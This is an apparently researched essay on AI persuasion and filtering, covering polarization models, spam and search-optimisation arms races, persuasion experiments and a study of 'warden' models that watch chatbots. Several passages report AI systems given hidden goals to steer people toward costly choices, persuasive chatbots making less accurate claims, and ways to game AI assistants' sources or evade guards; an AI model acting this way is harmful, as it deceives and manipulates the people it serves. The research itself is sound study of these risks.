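Bowen and colleagues also apply their model to American opinion on climate change. In 1997, 46% of both Democrats and Republicans thought that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2021, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought so. Simulations with modest misperception and slightly unbalanced circles of friends reproduce the main features of this split. Their explanation is therefore possible, but a simulation fitted to known figures can't rule out others, such as party leaders changing their message.

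### Why a sensible person may want a biased adviser

The neighbours might choose slanted filters even if they understood them perfectly. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argues that a rational decision-maker with imperfect advisers should sometimes seek out biased ones, even if they are no cheaper than neutral ones and she does not enjoy their bias. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy. A leader learns more when an adviser recommends something he would normally oppose than when a neutral adviser recommends the same thing.

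Suppose he now thinks the battery has a 30% chance of being good and she thinks 70%. Each will buy if they think the chance is at least 50%. Good batteries get a high test score half the time, a middle score 40% of the time and a low score 10% of the time. For bad batteries, the high and low figures are reversed. Neither neighbour has time to study scores, so each relies on an adviser who says only "buy" or "don't buy". An enthusiast says "buy" unless the score is low, and a sceptic says "buy" only if the score is high.

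The enthusiast is no use to the neighbour, because a "buy" from her raises his belief only to 44%, which is too low for him to act on. A "buy" from the sceptic raises it to 68%. He expects to make the right decision 78% of the time with the sceptic and 70% with the enthusiast. The householder expects to do better with the enthusiast, so it makes sense for each of them to pick the adviser who shares their leaning. Their beliefs then depend on the score as follows.

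| Test score | Neighbour's belief, after hearing the sceptic | Householder's belief, after hearing the enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| High | 68% | 81% |
| Middle | 19% | 81% |
| Low | 19% | 32% |

A middle score is equally common for good and bad batteries, so it carries no information about quality. Yet it widens the gap between the neighbours' beliefs from 40 points to 62, because each hears the advice they expected and counts it as mild confirmation. On average, the gap still narrows to about 32 points.

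Wing Suen's *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) shows how this preference for like-minded advisers can reinforce people's priors and slow their learning, and how the bias can become permanent if information is costly. After two rounds of "don't buy", the neighbour's belief that the battery is good has fallen to 12%, and even a high score would raise it only to 40%. If he has to pay for each further test and considers them one at a time, he stops there. A good battery has a 50% chance of not getting a high score on each test, so he permanently rejects a quarter of good batteries.

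The two neighbours' beliefs move apart because each filter AI reduces the score to a single word. If the filters passed on the actual score, a middle result would leave both neighbours' beliefs unchanged. Some people also correct for their advisers' slant. Lorenzo and Richter (2024) find that the slant people choose depends on the information they expect to receive anyway, which may explain why many follow like-minded media and still engage with opposing sources.

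Limited time can divide people even if every source is accurate. If the householder's AI ranks items by what interests her, she may read only about savings while her neighbour reads only about fires. Both could be right about what they have read and still disagree about whether to buy. Bowen and colleagues mention Perego and Yuksel (2022) among researchers who trace polarization to sources that are biased or cover several issues at once. *Bayesian Polarization* cites Nimark and Sundaresan (2019) for a model in which rational inattention makes polarization persist.

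### Rulers who want a divided public

None of these filters is meant to divide people. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what a ruling elite would do if it could reshape public opinion at a cost.

In Kunievsky's model, the elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change from one period to the next. It needs the support of at least half the public. It can shift support for a policy, but each additional point costs more than the last. Kunievsky measures polarization by how close the public is to an even split.

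Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the elite, and shifting support by x percentage points costs (x/20)². Policy A has 60% support. The elite wants A now but is equally likely to want A or B next time. If it leaves opinion alone and later wants B, it will have to pay 0.25 to bring support for A down to 50%, so it expects to pay 0.125. If it lowers support for A to about 57% now, it pays 0.03 today and expects to pay 0.06 later. The second option costs less in total, so the elite pays to weaken a majority that already agrees with it.

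Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves the public away from an even split, however long it rules. A divided public serves as insurance because the elite can tip it either way at little cost. When persuasion costs less, the elite is willing to shift opinion further. To get its way, it would shift support by at most 20 points at the original cost, and by at most 40 at a quarter of that cost. Kunievsky concludes that AI would make the public become divided faster.

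This changes when two rival elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. If today's ruler leaves support for its policy at 60%, the rival can cheaply lower it to 50% and enact the opposite policy. If the ruler raises support to 70%, reversing the majority would cost the rival as much as winning is worth. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". With two periods and the same numbers, the ruler's best choice depends on the cost of persuasion.

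| Price of persuasion | Largest shift the rival would pay for | Ruler moves support from 60% to |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 points | 70% |
| Half | 28 points | 78% |
| A quarter | 40 points | 60% (no change) |

As persuasion gets cheaper, the ruler at first seeks a larger consensus, because only a larger one is safe. Once persuasion is cheap enough, locking in a majority costs more than it is worth. Kunievsky's long-horizon results come only from computed examples, in which cheap persuasion brings back the drift toward an even split because neither elite can deter the other.

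Kunievsky measures polarization by how evenly the public splits between A and B, so a public in which half the people barely favour A and half barely favour B counts as fully polarized, although the two halves hardly disagree. The citizens in the model also have no filters. If filter AIs made opinion harder to shift, they would slow a single elite's efforts to change it, but they could also help a ruler with a rival to lock in its majority.

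### Chatbots that brought people closer

Experiments with real people have had more hopeful results, though the researchers usually chose the chatbot's aim. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in two trials with Americans, excluding anyone who started at the midpoint of the opinion scale.

In the first trial, 811 people gave their opinion of American support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, then talked to a chatbot for up to six minutes. One version tried to persuade them to choose the midpoint, which meant keeping support at its current level. The control version aimed to make them feel validated and more confident in their existing opinion.

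People who talked to the persuading chatbot ended up 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group did. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. Most participants didn't change their answer. About a month later, Walter reached 70% of participants with a follow-up disguised as an unrelated survey, and the effect was still significant. People also said they understood their opponents better, but they didn't like them any more than the control group did.

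The second trial, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus, and with a written list of the same arguments. The written list moved people furthest toward the midpoint. The chatbot's effect was smaller but significant. The human persuaders' effect was not significant, although Walter's abstract says all three reduced polarization. The differences among the three effects were too small to distinguish from chance. This trial also had no untreated group. Since nobody started at the midpoint, some of the movement toward it may have come from slightly careless answers the second time.

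Walter's persuading chatbot had a target that its users hadn't chosen, so it was not a loyal filter. He warns that partisans could use the same technique to manipulate people. Moving people to the midpoint also doesn't necessarily move them toward the truth. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that AI-written messages reinforced people's existing beliefs in Robb Willer's studies, which suggests that such messages could also widen divisions.

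An AI can argue the other side without steering its user toward a fixed answer. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue about issues such as postal voting. Most argued against a chatbot that took the opposite position, while 58 wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further toward the other side than people who defended theirs in an essay. Among people who had to argue against their own view, the chatbot produced no extra movement. Overall, the chatbot did no better than the essays at reducing hostility between the sides, but the essay group was small, so the comparison is imprecise. Among people who defended their own view, support for democratic norms fell in the chatbot group relative to the essay group.

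The chatbot's conversational style may also matter. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots oppose 1,035 people's views in different styles. Zhu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that active listening can reduce polarization.

All of these conversations were short, and nobody in them could switch to a more agreeable AI, as a householder can. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the validating chatbot more than the persuading one, although they said they learned less from it. Six minutes of validation didn't push liberals and conservatives further apart. But a company that trains a filter AI on its users' approval would reward it for dropping items they dislike, and the householder in the two-filter example became almost certain of something false after only ten days of such filtering.

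## What did spam, search optimisation and ad blocking show about such races?

Software filtered content on people's behalf long before AI assistants existed. Spam filters block unwanted email, search engines determine which websites people see, and ad blockers remove advertising from web pages. Persuaders adapted to each of these filters and the filters adapted in turn, but the three contests differed in who bore the burden and what got through.

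### What 350 million emails sold

The best measurement of what spam earned comes from inside a spamming operation. In 2008, a network of infected computers called Storm was emailing advertisements for an online pharmacy. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) ran eight of the machines that relayed instructions to the infected computers, and changed the links in those instructions. The emails went out as they would have anyway, but their links led to a harmless copy of the pharmacy's website. Anyone who tried to pay got an error message, and the researchers counted the attempt as a sale.

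| Stage, over 26 days | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million |
| Emails that receiving mail servers accepted | about 82.7 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The spam produced one sale for every 12.4 million emails, and the 28 shopping baskets totalled $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign probably took in around $7,000 a day.

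The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists to see how much spam the filters let through. About one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, on a slightly lenient setting, let through one in 760. Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the services based on one campaign.

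If every address had been as well protected as Gmail addresses, only about 24,000 of the emails would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of those would have had to produce a visit, a rate that hardly any advertisement achieves. Most of the visitors were therefore probably people with weaker filters or people who looked in their junk folders. Response rates by country also support this explanation. They varied widely, but countries that responded more to one kind of spam usually responded more to the other, so the researchers suspected that the differences came from filtering and education rather than taste.

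Storm also sent fake greeting cards that tricked people into installing its software. These drew visits at only about 1.5 times the rate of the pharmacy emails, but one visitor in 12 ran the program, whereas one pharmacy visitor in 376 tried to buy. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the card was free and the pharmacy asked for money. Still, the difference had more to do with what people found on the sites than with the filters.

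### Who paid for it

Spam was viable only because sending it cost so little. Kanich and colleagues cite estimates of at least $250 per thousand for advertising by post. At that price, each of the 28 sales would have cost about $3.1 million. Even hired spam, at a little under $80 per million emails, was too expensive. The campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send, and a spammer working on commission would have kept about half of the $2,731.88. Sending would have had to be roughly 20 times cheaper to make a profit, so the researchers suspect that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, on hijacked computers.

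*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of revenue therefore came with about $100 of costs to other people. Spammers don't pay for the reader's time or the mail provider's filter, so these costs give them no financial reason to stop.

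Better filters didn't stop spammers, at least at first. According to Kanich and colleagues, blacklists of known spamming machines led spammers to use infected home computers, and filters that checked the text led them to vary each message slightly. Both also led them to send more. If a filter blocks nine tenths of the messages that used to get through, a spammer can make up the loss by sending ten times as many, provided the extra ones cost almost nothing.

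### Adversarial classification

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned this race into a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which was then the standard kind. It treats the words of a message as independent evidence and adds up a score:

score = log(prior odds of spam) + sum over words of log[P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

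Spam filters move a message to the junk folder when its score exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to lose a real email than to let spam through.

The spammer moves next. He knows the filter's scores, and each change he makes to a message reduces his utility. He looks for the set of changes that would bring the score down to the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them if he would lose less than he gains by getting through. Suppose getting through gives him 20 units of utility, and adding an innocent word such as "seminar" takes away 1 unit and lowers the score by 0.5. If his message is 5 points over the threshold, he adds ten innocent words. If it is 12 points over, he would need 24 words, so he sends it unchanged and the filter catches it.

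Then the filter replies. When a message x′ arrives, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that he would turn into x′

This works because the spammer disguises his message only as much as he needs to. If the filter undoes any one of his changes, the score rises above the threshold again. An ordinary email about a seminar rarely scores so close to the threshold.

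Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows how many spam messages the filter missed when wrongly blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer does | Filter that doesn't expect it | Filter that does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
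| Adds words, up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps up to 20 words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

By adding twenty words, a spammer got every spam email past an ordinary filter. A filter designed to account for the added words did as well as if the spammer had done nothing, and it also let through two legitimate emails that the ordinary filter had blocked by mistake. Since the spammer now disguises anything that looks like spam, a message that openly looks like spam is more likely to be legitimate.

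Swapping in synonyms was harder to undo, and of these tactics it most resembles a language model rewording a sales pitch. The experiment also makes the filter look better than it would in practice, because it gives the filter exact values for what the spammer loses with each change and what he stands to gain.

When the spammer and the filter kept responding to each other, with the spammer adding words to his messages, neither reached a stable strategy. The spammer added the words most typical of legitimate mail, and when the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, he switched to others. The abandoned words then became rare in spam, so the filter counted them as legitimate again and he went back to them. The filter's results alternated between two levels from round to round, but were always better than those of a filter that didn't account for the spammer's tactics.

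Real spammers can't see a filter's scores, so Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, study how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to get past it. They found efficient methods for doing this against filters that add up scores, and showed that the methods work on real spam data. The practical defence is to make probing harder, for instance by limiting how many test messages one sender can try.

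### What has AI writing changed?

The available figures show no surge in spam so far. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classed 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam, compared with 56% in 2017 (reported in Bisson, 2018). The company counts only the spam it recognises in its own data, so it may miss messages that read like ordinary business mail. It also reports 15% more malicious and unwanted attachments in 2025 than in 2024.

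Phishing, in which a sender poses as someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money, has held steady too. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry group that collects samples, lists 3.8 million attacks in 2025 and 3.76 million in 2024. These counts are getting less reliable because mail systems increasingly stop users from forwarding the samples the group relies on. None of the figures shows how many messages an AI wrote or how many people believed them.

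One reason for the missing flood may be that mass spam earns too little to pay for better writing. Storm's pharmacy emails brought in about $8 per million, half of which would have gone to the pharmacy. If an AI could tailor each message for a hundredth of a cent, the tailoring would cost $100 per million, and the spammer would need about 25 times as many sales to cover it. A battery company that earns $1,000 on each sale would cover the same tailoring with one sale per ten million emails. So the bigger change may come from sellers of expensive products, including respectable companies, who never found crude spam worthwhile.

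### When the persuader wants a recommendation

A spammer only needs to get his message past the filter, but a website owner needs a search engine to rank his page above other people's. Search engine optimisation covers everything he does to achieve this, from clear headings that help the engine read a legitimate page to networks of fake links that make a worthless one look popular. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues listed this as an arms race, with site owners inflating their rankings and search engines changing their formulas to deflate them.

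*The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, a 2013 paper by Ron Berman and Zsolt Katona, shows that optimisation can help or harm the searcher, depending on which sites gain more from each visitor. In their model, the search engine measures the quality of websites with some error, and a site can pay to raise its position. If the better sites gain more from each visitor, they spend more on optimisation, which corrects some of the engine's mistakes. If the worse sites gain more, their spending makes the ranking worse, much as sellers of poor batteries crowded out sellers of sound ones in the junk mail example.

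This result changes when the search engine also sells advertisements next to its ranking. A low-quality site that would lose the contest for the top position can buy an advertisement instead, so it has less reason to optimise. Some optimisation can then improve the ranking, regardless of which sites gain most from visitors. But sites that spend money on optimisation have less left for advertisements, so the search engine usually earns less, and its interests may therefore conflict with those of searchers.

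Product reviews are a hard case for search engines because many review sites earn a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web carried commission links, yet most of the search results did. Pages with more of these links tended to have simpler text. Changes to how the engines ranked pages pushed out some spam, but the benefit was often temporary.

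The researchers also found it increasingly difficult to tell useful pages from spam. This matters more than the volume of spam. Readers can easily recognise a pharmacy spam email, but a review by someone who has tested ten batteries can contain the same sentences as one by someone who has tested none. The study measured the style of the pages and the links on them, not the quality of the recommended products, so it doesn't show how many people bought the wrong thing.

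Site owners now try to get their pages quoted by AI assistants, which answer a question by drawing on a few web pages. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named this practice in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, also from 2024. They rewrote web pages in nine ways and measured, across 10,000 questions, how much of the AI's answer then drew on each page. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised a page's share of the answer by up to about 40%. Repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, had little effect.

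When every page competing for an answer added references, the page that had ranked fifth in the search results more than doubled its share of the answer, while the top page's share fell by about 30%. Such optimisation could therefore help a small consumer group against a well-known company, at least until the company learns to write for the AI too. The experiment used models that are now old, so today's assistants may respond differently.

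None of this measures accuracy. Real statistics make a page more useful, but an assistant that doesn't check them will rate invented ones just as highly. If the householder's filter AI picks its sources this way, the battery company can persuade her without sending her anything.

### Ad blockers and the sites that fought back

An ad blocker works inside the reader's browser. It checks what a page is about to load against lists of known advertising addresses, maintained mostly by volunteers, and blocks any matches. When one volunteer adds an address, the blocker stops ads from that address for everyone who uses the list. The reader pays nothing, and the publisher loses the income from the blocked ads.

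Publishers responded with scripts that detect an ad blocker and then either display a request to turn it off or hide the article until the reader does. In *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking*, a 2016 study, Rishab Nithyanand and colleagues found such scripts on at least 6.7% of the 5,000 most popular websites. The scripts came from only 12 suppliers, so publishers could buy one ready-made, but the makers of ad blockers had only a few to defeat.

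In 2017, Grant Storey and colleagues argued in *The Future of Ad Blocking* that the reader's side should win the technical contest. The browser has more control over the page than the reverse, so a blocker can hide itself from the scripts that look for it. The law also requires advertisements to be recognisable to people, so a program that looks at the page as a person does can recognise them too. But two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, could make such a program miss an advertisement or block something else.

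The argument also holds only if the browser keeps serving the reader's interests. Google makes the most widely used browser, Chrome, and earns most of its money from advertising. Chrome's older extension system let a blocker use its own code to decide whether to block each request. Under the newer system, known as Manifest V3, a blocker mostly has to give Chrome a limited list of instructions in advance, which Chrome then applies. Google cited security, privacy and speed as its reasons for the change, and finished phasing out the older extensions in 2025. Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos compared old and new versions of several blockers that year and found no significant reduction in how much they blocked. Blocking may still get worse later, because a blocker that can't run its own code on each request has fewer ways to respond to new methods of evading it.

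### Paying the filter

Some advertisers stopped fighting ad blockers and agreed to meet their conditions. Since 2011, Adblock Plus, one of the most popular blockers, has let through advertisements that meet a standard called Acceptable Ads unless the user switches this off. The advertisements must be clearly labelled, fairly small, and placed where they don't interrupt reading. Most participants pay nothing, but under the published terms, a company that gains more than ten million extra views a month normally pays Eyeo, the firm behind Adblock Plus, 30% of the extra revenue.

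If a large advertising network recovers $10 million a year this way, it pays $3 million and keeps $7 million. The reader sees more ads than with a strict blocker, but less annoying ones than with no blocker. Advertisers also have a reason to make their ads quieter, just as the prosecutor improved his investigation to get past the filter with a standard of 0.9.

However, the prosecutor had to bring stronger evidence, whereas the Acceptable Ads standard is mostly about appearance. A small, well-labelled advertisement for a useless battery can pass. The filter's owner also earns more when more advertising gets through, so it has a reason to loosen the standard as far as it can without losing users. Anyone who objects can change one setting or install another blocker, but many people never touch a default setting, which weakens this check.

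### Where did the filters hold?

| | Spam | Search | Ad blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the cost | Readers and mail providers | Competing websites, and searchers who get poor results | Publishers |
| Can a persuader pay the gatekeeper? | Not a spammer like Storm | Yes, for labelled advertisements | Yes, with some blockers |
| What still gets through | A tiny share, mostly where filters are weak | Optimised pages that resemble useful ones | Approved advertisements, and any on sites that turn blockers away |

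Filters that pooled information across many users did well against spam. Kanich and colleagues studied a shared blacklist built from decoy addresses that attract spam. Once a machine was listed, most mail domains accepted less of its mail, though the filters may also have been learning to recognise the messages. Many small domains seemed to have no effective protection. The blacklist's effect suggests that a filter AI would work better if it learned from thousands of households rather than a single inbox.

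Search engines have more data than anyone, but pooling it didn't protect them from manipulation. They record what millions of people click on, but a reader who has just bought a mediocre battery because of a convincing review doesn't yet know it's mediocre, and may never report it to the search engine. Spam is easier to filter because readers recognise it on sight and can report it immediately. To judge a sales pitch, a filter AI would need different pooled data, such as how much each household saved after a year.

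Persuaders got through by paying the gatekeeper, but the result for users depended on what else the gatekeeper required. Under Acceptable Ads, readers got smaller advertisements, and in Berman and Katona's model, selling advertising can even improve the unpaid ranking. An AI assistant that sold recommendations without labelling them would give its user neither benefit, and she would find a paid recommendation harder to notice than an advertisement on a web page.

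Like spam, AI persuasion is nearly free to send, and a persuader AI could word its message differently for every household. Storm's messages also varied, and the big mail providers still caught nearly all of them. But Storm's senders were criminals advertising from hijacked computers, so a filter could block everything they sent without the reader missing much. The householder might want a battery, so her filter has to let the company's good offers through while stopping its misleading ones, which is closer to the problem search engines faced.

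Publishers could make readers switch off their ad blockers because the readers wanted the articles. A battery company, unlike a spammer, also has something the householder wants, so it could refuse to quote a price to her AI and insist that she talk to its sales agent herself. She can go elsewhere if other companies will deal with her AI, so the tactic is most useful to a seller with few competitors.

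## How far do AI persuaders move people, and how much do AI guards protect them?

A seller who makes the householder talk directly to its sales agent relies on the agent to change her mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people change minds, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 participants.

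In the first three experiments, each participant rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated her agreement again. Her partner was either a person or an AI such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell her which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best of them could win £1,000. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

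| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

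The coaching gave 43 debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any moment in their earlier conversations. Afterward, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

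### Why the AI did better

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, compared with 54 words and about a minute and a half for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

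So the AI's advantage over experts seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The experiment can't show that the claims themselves cause the advantage, because the limit changed length and speed together. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. This would be close to correlation neglect, and a sales agent could exploit it by splitting one battery test into ten claims.

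Since policy proposals have no correct answer, these experiments can't show whether anyone decided better.

### More persuasive and less accurate

*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) covers two earlier papers, both from December 2025. One, published in *Science* by a team that Hackenburg also led, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British participants and more than 700 political topics. According to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), a conversation moved people by about 10 points on average and was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message. Models that used more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the person made little difference.

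The researchers also checked 466,769 claims from these conversations. The harder the chatbots tried to persuade people, the less accurate their claims became, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If the same holds for sales agents, a company that trains its agent only to make sales will tend to get one that makes more false claims, even if nobody at the company asks for them.

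In the other paper, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in a national election. About one in ten voters in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the candidate, as did one in 25 in the United States. An AI fact-checking tool rated more claims as inaccurate when chatbots argued for right-leaning candidates than when they argued for left-leaning ones.

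Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is more hopeful about persuasion that works through facts. He expects people to trust models less if the models often make up facts. But participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments barely noticed false claims during the conversation, so people would probably lose trust only if they discovered the falsehoods later or someone else checked the claims. A filter AI could check them while the householder is still deciding.

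### How much the choice of model matters

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about the American minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, they always argued against the participant's view. The next table shows the increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

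| Model | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

The individual estimates are imprecise, but the four models ranked in the same order on both issues. The gap between the best and the worst is about seven people in a hundred. All four were on general sale, so a company would gain no lasting advantage from using the best one if its rivals could buy it too. The developers have since replaced these models.

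In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, and a real campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation lasted seven turns, so the extra time may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues found an effect about four times that of television advertisements, but Chen and colleagues point out that the advertisement figures came from earlier studies with different participants.

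Their results also complicate the explanation based on volume. They told half of the chatbots to rely on information, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, and found no overall gain. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Across the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with a change of mind, while urging the person to act, for instance by calling a state representative, had a strong one. The chatbots may simply have urged action more often with people who already seemed receptive.

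### What is left after ten months

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about the policy proposals, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

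This fading protects people more when they decide long after the persuasion. It can weaken a political campaign's effect before polling day, but it doesn't protect a householder who signs a battery company's contract before the effect fades.

### A guard that can only advise

None of the participants in these studies had their own AI to help them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave one to some of their 120 participants. Each person made four decisions after talking to an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which plan to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person toward a fund with a high broker's fee.

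The guard, which the researchers call a warden, was a second and less capable model that read the conversation. It was a filter AI that only annotates, meaning it could send the person private notes but couldn't block or change anything. One of its notes warned that a coding assistant had asked for access to all of the user's personal files, which a website project didn't need.

People made the choice favored by the AI with a hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the guard and 30.4% of the time with it. The guard reduced the rate by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board plan and 19 for hiring, though the hiring result could be due to chance. The experiment had no group that decided without AI, so the 65.4% may include some choices people would have made anyway. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a guard.

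The guard also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a guard made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the guard sometimes flagged a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths as steering.

Whether a guard is worth having therefore depends on how often the householder meets a manipulative AI. If a fraction q of the AIs she talks to have a hidden goal, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad for her, the guard helps when

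35.0q > 8.6(1 − q)

or when q is above about 20%. Someone who mostly deals with honest agents would do better with a guard that speaks up less often.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which another language model took the person's place. In the main set, which covered 14 kinds of decision, the guard reduced the hidden-goal AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. The rate fell to 13.5% with a guard no more capable than the model it protected, and to 10.8% with one as capable as the persuader. This suggests that a household wouldn't need an AI as powerful as the company's. Notes that gave reasons worked much better than notes that only warned of risk.

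The simulations overstate the guard's effect on people, because the models followed its advice far more closely than the human participants did. The guard also did more harm in the simulations, where honest agents lost 14.8 points. At those rates, it would help only if at least about two in five AIs had a hidden goal.

### What the guard didn't face

The guard's 30.4% result comes from tests against a persuader that hadn't adapted to it and had no reason to. Wachowiak and colleagues' printed instructions for the persuader don't mention the guard, and the persuader couldn't see the guard's notes. A commercial sales agent would have plenty of chances to learn what triggers a widely used guard. In both Liu and Sinchaisri's model and Dalvi and colleagues' spam experiment, persuaders did better once they anticipated the other side's AI.

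The guard had instructions to look for false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and growing pressure. An agent that gave the householder 37 accurate facts in favour of a battery and none against it might do none of these things. Wachowiak and colleagues tested persuaders with hidden goals, while Hackenburg and colleagues' AIs argued openly for one side. A guard that works well against the first kind of persuader could therefore miss the second.

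The human experiment was also small and short. It can't show whether people would start to ignore the notes after a month of false alarms, or become less careful because they had a guard.

### Good talkers can be poor listeners

A guard that checks facts also has to decide which ones are worth checking. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests this skill with a game. In one version, a sender knows 12 facts about a used car and decides which to state, omit or misstate. The receiver can check only six of the facts, and pays for each check. It then estimates all 12. The sender gains if the estimates are flattering, and the receiver gains if they are accurate.

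Five language models played both roles against one another in scenarios about used cars, job applicants and insurance claims. The scores below are based on their head-to-head results, and higher scores are better.

| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.07 |

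Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill at persuading and skill at resisting persuasion are "largely inverse". Among the top four models, the better persuaders tend to be worse at resisting. But GPT-4.1 mini is the worst at both, and when it is included, the two sets of scores are almost uncorrelated. It is safer to conclude that a model's skill at persuading is a poor guide to its skill at resisting persuasion, so a householder shouldn't choose a filter AI for how well the model persuades.

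The researchers also varied what the receiver could check. When it couldn't check anything, the sender lied and exaggerated far more, and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out the unfavourable facts instead. A guard with good access to records would therefore face fewer lies, but it would have to look harder for what a seller had left out.

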